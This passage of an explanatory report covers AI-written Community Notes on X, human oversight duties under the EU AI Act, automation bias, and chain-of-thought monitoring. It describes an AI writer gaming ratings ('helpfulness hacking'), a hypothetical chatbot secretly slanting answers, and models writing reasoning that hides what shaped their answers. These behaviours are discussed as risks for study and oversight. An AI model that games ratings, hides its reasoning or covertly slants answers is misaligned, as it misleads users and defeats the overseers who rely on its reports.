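Collaborative notes, which X introduced in February 2026, combine the two roles. When an established contributor asks for a note, AI drafts one, and other contributors rate it or suggest changes. According to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*, the system reviews the suggestions and decides whether a new version is a meaningful improvement. Contributors therefore have less control over the wording than if they wrote the note themselves, but their ratings still count.

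In all these arrangements, a group does the reviewing that organisations usually give to one person. This gives some protection against automation bias, because one careless rater who accepts whatever a machine produces cannot get a note published alone. The group can still make a mistake if raters on both sides find the same false statement convincing.

### Do AI notes succeed more often?

In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for the R Street Institute, Purnell (2026) examined 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. Twenty-four AI accounts wrote 31,464 of them. X showed 18.0 per cent of the AI notes and 8.9 per cent of the human ones. Among notes that raters judged either helpful or not helpful, the helpful share was 88.8 per cent for AI notes and 68.5 per cent for human notes.

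In a field study, by contrast, X showed a smaller share of AI notes than of human ones. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built their own AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X showed 13.07 per cent of the AI notes and 18.02 per cent of the human ones.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of posts. Human volunteers can write about any post, while AI writers work from lists of posts that other users have already questioned. Human notes succeeded 8.9 per cent of the time across the whole programme and about twice as often on posts that Li and Bakker's AI writer had also chosen. R Street's comparison therefore favours AI writers somewhat, because they work on posts where any note is more likely to succeed.

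R Street's human total also includes notes arguing that a post is not misleading, which made up about 18 per cent of human notes. AI writers cannot submit them, and X does not show them to the public. Without them, the human success rate would be at most about 10.9 per cent, so they account for only a small part of the gap.

People could write a note as soon as they saw a post, but X offered posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them. On posts with both kinds of note, 66 per cent of the human notes came before the AI ones. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings and AI notes 22, so the penalty held back more of the AI notes. The AI median also includes notes on nearly 800 posts that no human had written about, some of which may have attracted few raters.

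To remove the head start, Li and Bakker kept only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, and recalculated the scores. AI notes then had an average helpfulness of 0.21, a small advantage over the 0.18 for human notes. Very few notes of either kind passed the threshold in the reduced data, so chance could explain the difference in how many did.

The AI notes' advantage also varied with the raters' politics. On the scale from 0 to 1, centrist and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. The study covers a single AI writer, and the people who built it ran the tests.

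### X's own AI writer

The third set of data comes from X. Miller and colleagues studied the Community Writer, X's own AI system, over four weeks in June 2026. It wrote 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those shown to the public, while using only 22 per cent of the ratings.

It gets these results by discarding most posts and draft notes before anybody rates them. In those four weeks, the broadest of X's feeds contained 682,889 posts. A model that predicts which posts will end up with a helpful note removed 83 per cent of them. Two versions of Grok researched the rest and drafted notes for 76,787 posts. After more automated filtering, the system submitted notes on 8,981 posts, and human raters approved notes on 946.

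Another model tracks incoming ratings and deletes notes that are likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but a few early raters can cause a note to be deleted before a wider group has seen it. Deletion also makes it harder to compare the quality of notes, because those deleted early never receive an unhelpful verdict.

In *Briefing*, an item written with the news site Indicator, DiResta (2026) found that about 9 per cent of all the Community Writer's notes, including deleted ones, had succeeded. Other leading AI writers did about as well, and some of the most prolific human writers did better.

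### Speed and coverage

Miller and colleagues report that the number of helpful notes per day rose by 86 per cent between September 2025 and September 2026. In June, 42 per cent of the posts with a helpful note had no proposal from a human, and 30 per cent had none from an AI system.

Miller and colleagues interpret the 42 per cent to mean that human contributors were content with the AI note. But people have little reason to write a note when a reasonable one is already there, so some AI notes may have replaced human ones that would have come later. Purnell found that human contributors wrote between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month up to March 2026, which suggests that until then AI notes had mostly added to human notes rather than replaced them. AI's share of visible notes has grown a great deal since.

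AI writers have also become faster. When the Community Writer and another writer both wrote notes on a post, the Community Writer was first 60 per cent of the time. It can use X's broadest feed, which X restricts to AI writers with a strong recent record. Posts in that feed have a median age of about three hours, compared with ten hours in the narrowest feed.

Writing notes faster does not shorten the wait for ratings. In Purnell's data, the median time from writing a note to a first verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones. The delay matters because a note cannot affect people who have already seen and shared the post. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared.

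### The limits of volunteer attention

Most notes never get a verdict. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 87.1 per cent still needed more ratings and only 9.4 per cent were rated helpful. The backlog predates the AI writers, and DiResta reports that its share of notes has been fairly stable for three years. In June 2026, 54 per cent of the notes in the backlog had fewer than 10 ratings. The rest had enough ratings to be eligible for a verdict but not enough agreement among raters.

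AI writers waste some of this attention on posts that don't need a note. This was the most common reason raters gave for marking an AI note as unhelpful. They gave it in 50.6 per cent of such ratings, compared with 42.4 per cent for human notes. One AI note correctly explained where a character in a meme came from, but the post was only a joke. Purnell estimates that volunteers spent about 6,900 hours rating AI notes as unnecessary.

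Overall, though, AI notes needed less attention from raters for each note shown. Purnell counted 304 ratings for every AI note shown and 908 for every human one. Some of that difference again reflects the choice of posts. Miller and colleagues found that 29 per cent of ratings on the Community Writer's notes were for notes that the public eventually saw, compared with 17 per cent for the programme's best-performing writers.

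The supply of human writers is a greater worry than the supply of raters. About 605,000 people write or rate notes in a month, but only about 40,000 of them write. Of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40 per cent were still writing a year later, compared with 31 per cent of those who started in the second half of 2024. Indicator reported that the number of active writers mostly fell during 2025.

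AI may be part of the reason. Indicator describes a working paper by Zhou and Hou, who estimated what would have happened to Community Notes if X had not introduced Grok. In the three months after Grok arrived, requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below that estimate. People who can ask Grok whether a post is true and get an immediate answer have less need to request a note.

Miller and colleagues hope that volunteers will stay if more of the notes they rate are published. A study of note writers gives this idea little support. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared people whose first note scored just above 0.4, the threshold for publication, with people whose first note scored just below it. The two groups' notes were almost equally good. It was unclear whether publication made people more likely to write again.

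Purnell suggests adding AI raters trained to represent different political viewpoints, with ratings that count for less than people's. This would shorten the queue, but it would weaken the human check that justified letting AI write notes. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company make especially similar mistakes. If Grok rated notes that Grok had written, it could easily approve its own errors.

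### Accurate notes that never appear

The requirement for agreement can also block true corrections. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes claims that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The evidence was a screenshot of changing vote totals, taken while the Associated Press (AP) was updating its figures. The AP, California's governor and law enforcement officials disputed the allegations, and both humans and AI systems wrote notes, but none passed.

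If one camp approves of a correction and the other rejects it, the software attributes the approval to viewpoint and gives the note a low helpfulness score. It does the same with a false partisan note, because it cannot distinguish the two from ratings alone. The absence of a note is therefore weak evidence that a political post is true.

Organised groups can exploit this. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that gained "helpful" status about three hours after it was proposed. The person whose post it corrected then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate it unhelpful, and within about a day it had lost that status. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center found at least 20 other similar appeals from that channel and one other.

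AI writers also have difficulty with fast-moving stories. DiResta built an AI writer to correct election rumours, and she approves each note before it goes to the raters. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so her system often has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat what an official has already published. On election day, officials may be too busy to publish an explanation.

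### Training AI to please raters

Li and colleagues proposed using the ratings to train AI writers. A model would predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a draft, calculate the resulting helpfulness score, and reward the writer for drafts with high scores. They warned that this could lead to "helpfulness hacking", in which a writer learns to produce notes that seem neutral and well sourced but are wrong. It could also make every note sound equally bland.

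X now trains AI on community data, though it has not said that it uses exactly this method. For its Community Writer, X gave one of the two Grok models extra training on what people had previously found helpful, and trained one of the filters to predict whether raters would approve a note.

The reasons raters gave in Purnell's data fit this concern but don't prove it. Raters complained of opinion or speculation less often when rejecting AI notes than when rejecting human notes (28.4 compared with 39.2 per cent), and the same was true of argumentative or biased language (21.2 compared with 33.3 per cent). But they called the two kinds of note incorrect almost equally often (31.9 and 31.6 per cent).

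Independent checks of accuracy would be better evidence. In 2024, before X admitted AI writers, medical professionals judged 97 per cent of 205 notes about COVID-19 to be accurate, in a study that both X and its outside researchers cite. An AI writer trained on ratings could be less accurate than those notes without having a lower approval rate, particularly on subjects where most raters know little and neither political camp has a reason to look for the mistake.

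### How control became concentrated again

AI's share of visible notes grew quickly. The Columbia Journalism Review reported an early analysis that found eight AI accounts were writing 5 to 10 per cent of these notes each day. By January 2026 AI's share was about 18 per cent. It peaked at 58.84 per cent on 5 May, counting collaborative notes, according to the online tracker *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*. Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 per cent of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May.

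At the time, Indicator attributed this to a small group of hobbyists and researchers. Purnell also believed that small operators, often individuals, ran the most productive AI writers, and argued that state regulation of AI would burden such operators. X's paper and software, published in the autumn, showed that X itself produced most of the AI notes. DiResta reports that in September 2026, six accounts run by X wrote 55 per cent of all visible notes and more than 90 per cent of the notes by AI writers.

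X's rules tend to widen the lead of writers who do well early. A writer that doubles its success rate from 10 to 20 per cent can submit ten times as many notes. A strong record also gives a writer access to the broadest feed and to live ratings, which help it decide what to delete. Of 65 AI accounts that began the admission process, only 19 were still active in June.

The Community Writer has to follow the same rules, and Miller and colleagues say that it receives no posts through private channels. But X can run Grok and search its own network for free, while outsiders have to pay for both. Few volunteers could afford to draft as many notes as X's writer did in June, when it produced about 240,000, of which about 3,600 were rated helpful.

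The human raters still limit how X can use this position. If the company steered its AI writer towards one political side, raters would fail to agree on many of its notes. Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes at X, told Indicator that the growing number of AI notes on the site shows people value them. X also publishes the ratings and the scoring code, so outsiders can check whether the company applied its own threshold, as Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues did, whereas Grokipedia's readers have no comparable safeguards.

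X still sets the threshold and decides which posts AI writers receive and how many notes each may submit. It has published the Community Writer's prompts, but they reveal little about the more specialised of the two Grok models, which has only a brief prompt because training shaped most of its behaviour.

Raters also cannot approve notes that were never written, and they would see no sign of it if X's software skipped posts about a particular subject or person. Musk's own posts are an obvious test, since he helped to spread the claims about the Los Angeles vote. Human volunteers can still write about any post, and in June they wrote the only notes on nearly a third of the posts that received a helpful one. If more volunteers leave, fewer people will notice which posts X's software skips. Researchers could use the public data to look for such gaps by comparing the posts that human and AI writers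 choose, but only while enough humans are still writing.

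## The EU AI Act's duties to explain and to keep humans in charge

X chose to give human raters the final decision on AI-written notes, and it could reverse that choice. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, makes human oversight a legal duty for some uses of AI. It also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI and to explain certain decisions. The Act covers AI systems that companies sell or use in the EU, even if those companies are based elsewhere.

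The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and influencing elections, and safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary chatbot belongs to neither group.

The Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a deployer as any person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A newspaper that drafts articles with a chatbot is therefore a deployer, and its readers are among the people the Act is meant to protect.

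### Five articles and their dates

Articles 5, 13, 14, 50 and 86 of the EU AI Act contain the main rules on manipulation, explanation and human control. The European Commission publishes the Act's current wording online.

| Article | Who owes the duty | To whom | What they owe | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Providers and deployers | Everyone | Not to offer or use AI that manipulates people into harmful decisions | 2 February 2025 |
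| 13 | Providers of high-risk systems | Deployers | Instructions covering accuracy, limits and how to interpret outputs | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (products) |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Deployers and their overseers | A design that lets people monitor, override and stop the system | Same as Article 13 |
| 50 | Providers and deployers | People who use a system or see its output | Notices, machine-readable marks and labels | 2 August 2026, with extra time for marking by older systems |
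| 86 | Deployers of Annex III systems | People affected by a decision | An explanation of the decision and the AI's part in it | 2 August 2026 |

The ban on manipulation covers only cases that meet several conditions at once, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The aim or effect must be to materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. This distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so, whether or not anyone intended the harm. The FTC's test for deception in the United States has no such threshold of harm.

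Article 14 requires less than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests, because overseers generally do not have to approve each output before it takes effect. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match, though EU or national law can waive this for policing and border control. The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

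### What the 2026 amendment changed

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them by 16 months because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. High-risk systems in regulated products have until August 2028.

If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the new start date, the Act will apply to it only once its design changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. AI products change often, so the number of older systems the Act covers will depend largely on which updates regulators regard as significant.

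The amendment also weakened a duty that affects how well people oversee AI. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Union also tightened the Act by adding two bans to Article 5, on AI that produces sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on AI that produces child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026, but neither concerns political manipulation.

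### A chatbot and a political question

When a voter asks a general chatbot which party has the better housing policy, the provider must make sure the voter knows the answer comes from an AI system, unless this is obvious. It must also mark the text in a form that software can detect. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add these marks.

Few of the Act's other duties apply. Article 50 requires a visible label on some AI-written texts about public affairs, but only if somebody publishes them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) exclude a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it. The chatbot is not high-risk either, because that classification depends on the purpose the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical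 documents. The voter therefore has no right under Article 86 to learn why the chatbot preferred one party, and Article 14 does not require anyone to oversee its answers.

The voter will know that a machine wrote the answer, but not what instructions or training shaped it. A provider could secretly tell the chatbot to favour one party and still comply with Article 50. Article 5 might prohibit this, but a regulator would have to show that the instruction distorted decisions and was likely to cause significant harm. That could be difficult, since the hidden persuasion that Velez and colleagues tested had very little effect on opinion. It is also unclear whether voting on the basis of slanted information counts as significant harm.

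A European investigator could at least get evidence more easily than an outside researcher. The amendment made the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the supervisor of most systems whose provider also develops the underlying general-purpose model. The Office can order a company to give access to its system, explain how it works and preserve documents. Its officials can also enter offices, copy records and question staff. They could use these powers to look for a secret instruction or slanted fine-tuning, but only to establish a breach of the Act.

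Under separate rules, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published for them in 2025 lists harmful manipulation as one of these risks. This obliges companies to consider manipulation of large populations, which a notice on a chat screen does little to prevent. But providers make the assessment themselves, and users don't receive an explanation of any particular answer.

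### A system built to influence votes

Annex III covers AI intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. The examples of high-risk systems in the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* include a chatbot that talks with voters to win support for a candidate, software that targets political advertisements, and an application that recommends a party after asking about a voter's opinions. A chatbot that neutrally tells people where and when to vote is not high-risk.

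From December 2027, the provider of a campaign chatbot will have to give the campaign proper instructions and build in the means of human oversight, and the campaign will have to appoint somebody to carry out that oversight. Until then, the main duty is to let voters know that they are talking to AI, a duty that already applies to every chatbot.

The overseer would work for the campaign, which weakens the safeguard. That person has good reason to stop the chatbot from inventing a quotation, which would embarrass the campaign, but much less reason to stop it from misleading people with true statements about an opponent's record. One person also could not read 50,000 conversations in an evening, so the overseer would probably look at samples and alerts, and keep the power to switch the system off.

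Small differences in design can also take a product out of the high-risk group. The European Commission excludes a system that drafts slogans and messages for a party to review and deliver, because the system does not reach voters directly. Yet the campaign could send voters the same words a high-risk chatbot would have used. The exclusion makes sense if the party's staff read the drafts critically, but it rewards campaigns for adding a reviewer who may do very little.

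In *Intentionality Unlocked*, the European Partnership for Democracy says its earlier analysis found that the Act did not seem protective enough. The Act's reliance on intended purpose is a clear weakness. A general chatbot with a hidden political slant may reach far more voters than a campaign's own tool, yet its provider can avoid the high-risk category by never offering it for influencing voters. An investigator who found an internal instruction to help one party could argue that the real purpose was different, but the law starts from what the provider has written about its product.

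Article 86 would rarely help voters here. It gives rights to people when a deployer makes a decision about them that has serious effects, such as refusing a loan, whereas a campaign chatbot is used to change a decision that voters make themselves.

### A news text that an editor has reviewed

A newspaper that uses AI to write about a council decision must label the article as AI-generated, because it publishes the text to inform people about a matter of public interest. It can omit the label if the article has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Even then, the provider of the writing tool must mark the output as AI-generated in a form that software can detect.

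In its guidelines, the European Commission requires a reviewer with relevant knowledge and professional judgement to examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check the facts. Editorial control requires a responsible editor with the power to approve, change or reject the text for reasons of substance. A spelling check, a quick approval or a review by another AI system does not qualify. If AI makes a substantial change after the editor has signed off, the exemption no longer applies.

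The publisher must also let readers find out who is responsible for the text and how to contact them, so that somebody answers for it as they would for a reporter's article. A website that posts AI articles about EU policy without deliberate review must label them. Grokipedia seems much closer to that example than to the newspaper. Ratings on X would probably not count as review, because volunteer raters do not need relevant professional knowledge and nobody takes editorial responsibility for the result.

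There is a good case for the exemption. Newspapers use software at many stages, and a label on every article that involved AI would tell readers little about its accuracy. Readers might also distrust a carefully checked article with a label more than a careless one written by a person. The exemption gives publishers a reason to pay for checking, since doing so lets them avoid the label.

Readers lose a warning in return for a check they cannot see. If an editor approves a fluent but misleading article in two minutes, the page does not show how brief the review was. A regulator can demand evidence, but it would have to suspect a problem first. Breaches of Article 50 carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Addleshaw Goddard. Publishers can show compliance by following professional standards or the European Commission's voluntary code of practice on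 AI-generated content.

The labelling duty also misses many outsiders who spread AI-written material. A private person who posts AI-written political claims as a hobby is not a deployer. A foreign propaganda operation may be one, since the Act covers output used in the EU, but it is unlikely to label its work or pay a fine.

### The right to an explanation

People in the EU already had a right to information about automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The Court of Justice clarified that right on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The refusal was puzzling because, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), CK's credit score was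 good.

The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) requires an explanation to enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, but according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, it does not have to hand over its algorithm. The company must give any information it claims is a trade secret to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

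Most customers would have little use for a formula. The judgment suggests telling people how much different personal data would have changed the result. Suppose a phone company refuses a contract to anyone who scores below 60, and an applicant scores 55 after losing 8 points for moving house three times in two years. The company could tell her that she would have scored 63 and received the contract if she had not moved. She could then check the record of her addresses or argue that moving house is a poor reason to refuse her a phone. The explanation helps only if it accurately reflects how the system reached its decision, which is easier to check for a points system like this than for a large language model.

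The GDPR right mainly concerns decisions that a machine makes without meaningful human involvement. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output, so a bank could not avoid the duty to explain by having an employee confirm each refusal. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III. It is limited to people who consider that a significant decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, and it applies only where no other EU law already gives them that right. AlgoSoc therefore expects it to have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR. BEUC (2026), which represents European consumer organisations, campaigned for the right and wants explanations detailed enough for consumers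 to contest a decision.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since August 2026. But the 2026 amendment postponed the provisions that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, so a deployer could argue that nobody can use the right until December 2027. If that argument fails, deployers already owe explanations but are not yet entitled to the technical information that Article 13 will require providers to supply.

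### Whether overseers catch machine errors

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right. Participants with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and followed its advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. In *Automation bias* (2012), Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 studies and estimated that wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent.

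Recent experiments with language models have found the same tendency, including among professionals. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Half saw correct advice from ChatGPT, and the others saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9 per cent in the first group and 73.3 per cent in the second. The doctors were free to ignore the advice, and they had more training than most overseers are likely to receive under the EU's weakened duty.

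Bias is even harder to catch than a wrong diagnosis, because each recommendation can look reasonable by itself. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations with the help of a simulated AI system. People who had no AI recommendations, or unbiased ones, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, people favoured it too in up to 90 per cent of cases.

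The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested oversight of this kind with 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy, who made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Its report, *The impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), found that they were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not remove the system's discrimination. Their own biases also influenced their decisions, which meant the result could be unfair even when the system was fair.

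*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people attempted puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot, and the researchers secretly controlled whether it was right. Compared with having no chatbot, accuracy in the first experiment was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

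These experiments count against the idea that a person who can overrule a machine will usually do so when it is wrong, but they don't show that overseers are useless. Most participants were using AI to help with a task, and nobody had appointed them to look for its mistakes. They also worked alone, without colleagues to consult or a reputation to protect. On X, where people's only task is to rate notes, they withhold approval from most AI notes.

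### When review makes results worse

A reviewer can also change something that was right. Suppose a newspaper's reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors in AI-written articles but wrongly "corrects" 2 per cent of the articles that had no error. For 1,000 articles, the results depend on how good the AI system is:

| Articles with an error before review | Errors the reviewer misses | Errors the reviewer adds | Articles with an error after review |
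|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 18 | 58 |
| 50 | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| 10 | 4 | 20 | 24 |

Review removes many errors when the system is often wrong, but adds more than it removes when the system is rarely wrong. If the system's error rate is *e*, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of errors and introduces errors into a share *f* of correct articles, then review reduces the number of errors only when *ce* is greater than *f*(1 − *e*). With these figures, the break-even error rate is about 3.2 per cent.

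The results of 106 experiments, combined in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), fit this pattern. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when people were better at the task than the AI system, and to underperform it when the AI system was better. As models improve, a human reviewer who once raised accuracy may start to lower it.

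However, the calculation wrongly treats all errors as equally serious. An editor who misses several wrong dates but stops one false accusation of fraud may still be worth having. The calculation also assumes that everybody agrees on what an error is. In politics, people need to decide what makes an account fair as well as whether each statement is true, and an AI system's high score on factual questions doesn't settle what is fair.

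### The case for mandatory oversight

Many arguments for human oversight, including the argument from responsibility, hold even if people are no better than machines at finding mistakes. A court can order a publisher to pay damages, and an employer can dismiss an editor, but neither can usefully punish a language model. The exemption for reviewed news follows this reasoning by requiring somebody to be responsible for the text. That responsibility also gives the person a reason to look for mistakes.

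The power to stop a system is probably the most dependable part of Article 14, since it doesn't require an overseer to find a subtle slant among thousands of ordinary answers. It is useful even when someone else notices the problem. Journalists and users spotted Grok's remarks about South Africa in May 2025, but only xAI could change the system prompt. A clear duty to have someone available who understands the system and has the authority to halt it could shorten such incidents.

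People may also have information about a situation that the system lacks. Raters on X recognised a post as a joke after an AI writer had treated it as a claim needing correction. A local editor may know that a councillor and a builder with the same surname are brother and sister, or that a quotation comes from a notorious forgery. This knowledge is most useful in unusual cases, where a model's training is least likely to help.

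Human approval also limits scale, because an organisation that must have a person read every article cannot publish 100,000 a day. The requirement slows useful work as well as propaganda, but it makes flooding the public with AI-written text more expensive. More people also know what the organisation is doing, and an employee who sees a slanted instruction can refuse to follow it or tell a journalist.

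### The case against, and remedies people have tested

Whether editors really review AI-written articles often depends on how much time they have. An editor who has to check 60 articles in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, without breaks. Checking an article's sources properly may take nearly as long as writing it, which would remove much of the saving that led the newspaper to use AI. Competition therefore pushes publishers towards the cursory approval that the European Commission's guidelines rule out.

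Giving reviewers more work can also weaken oversight. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in an annotation task. When participants had to correct the errors they flagged, they engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. Participants sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those enthusiastic about it, so an organisation may get better oversight by choosing its reviewers carefully.

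A person overseeing an AI system that others designed can be blamed for its failures despite having little control over it. Elish (2019) calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Article 26 of the Act offers some protection by requiring deployers to give overseers authority and support. But In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* finds the Act unclear about what those who use AI must do, which makes it easier for an organisation to blame the individual.

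After examining 41 such policies, Green (2022) argues more broadly in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people cannot perform the oversight the policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the employee who approves the results. Green would require the agency to justify using the system at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public can review and approve the plan.

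Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find a similar gap in European law. The Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but awareness is difficult to enforce and may not change behaviour. The bias may also come from conditions in the deployer's workplace, such as deadlines, rather than from the provider's design. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards for high-risk systems to draw on research into how people use AI, and both providers and deployers to be accountable for the results.

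Some ways of reducing the bias have worked in experiments. In a study of 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021, *To Trust or to Think*) tested designs that make users think before accepting an AI system's advice, for instance by having them decide for themselves before they see its answer. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a company that wants satisfied users has a reason to leave those designs out.

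Explanations can make people rely more on a language model's answers, including the wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), by Sunnie Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, found this effect among 308 people who answered questions with a model's help. They relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or its explanation contradicted itself. An editor may therefore gain more from links to the evidence than from a persuasive account of the reasoning.

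Other measures have had partial success. Wilson and colleagues found that taking a test of unconscious associations before choosing candidates made people 13 per cent more likely to select those who did not fit common stereotypes about race and status. When Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them how they were doing, people performed better, but a faulty chatbot still lowered their accuracy.

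The Act's rule for biometric identification also suggests adding a second reviewer. As with a second chatbot, this helps most when the two reviewers don't make the same mistakes, so one of them should judge the matter before seeing the AI output.

Regulators could also measure oversight directly. Airports already insert occasional images of weapons into X-ray scans to estimate how many real ones security staff would miss. Similarly, a newspaper could insert known errors into some AI-written drafts, record how many its editors catch, and remove the rest before publication. The results would give a regulator better evidence that editors check the drafts than a written editorial policy would, and would show editors when they had begun to approve drafts too easily.

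## Reading a model's written reasoning

Someone who receives a legally required explanation has to trust that it describes how the system reached its decision. For a language model, the text it writes before answering is often the closest thing to a record of that process.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. A language model produces text in small pieces, called tokens, and each token depends on everything already written. If the model has written that a tax would raise £3 billion and cost £1 billion in refunds, it can use both figures in the next step. Companies train models to work this way by giving them problems with checkable answers and rewarding attempts that end correctly. This training rewards useful steps, whether or not they accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

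### How the text can expose an intention to mislead

Suppose a chatbot has a hidden instruction to favour one party, and a voter asks it about housing policy. Every statement in its answer may be true. But if its chain of thought includes a plan to leave out the other party's best proposal, anyone who reads it can see that the answer is meant to mislead, which a fact-checker would miss.

In July 2025 Simon Willison asked Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and told it to answer in one word. The displayed reasoning showed that Grok had searched X for Elon Musk's views before answering, which the answer alone would not have revealed. Willison found no instruction to do this in the system prompt. xAI later acknowledged the behaviour and changed the prompt.

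No company has enough staff to read millions of chains of thought, so developers use a second AI model, called a monitor, to read them and flag anything suspicious. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, published in December 2025, reports that monitoring chains of thought can work far better than monitoring only a model's actions and answers.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why a chain of thought might reveal a model's intentions. Some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning, and models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to. The first reason offers more protection, because a model that needs written reasoning to carry out a plan can't easily leave the plan out of that reasoning. The second is a tendency that further training could change.

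### Why the text need not be faithful

A model does a great deal of calculation before it produces each token, and none of it has to appear in the text. The model can reach an answer internally and then write a plausible argument that leads to it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. They gave models example questions in which the correct option was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote arguments to support it. The researchers reviewed 426 of these explanations and found the pattern mentioned in only one.

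This limits the kinds of manipulation a reader can find. A model's reasoning may well mention an instruction in the system prompt, because the instruction is part of the text the model works from. A slant from fine-tuning or the original training data may instead affect which facts the model produces first, without giving it any text to mention. Someone reading the reasoning is therefore more likely to notice a planned manipulation than a bias acquired in training.

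### Testing faithfulness with a hint

Researchers can't directly observe what caused a model's answer, so they introduce a possible cause themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

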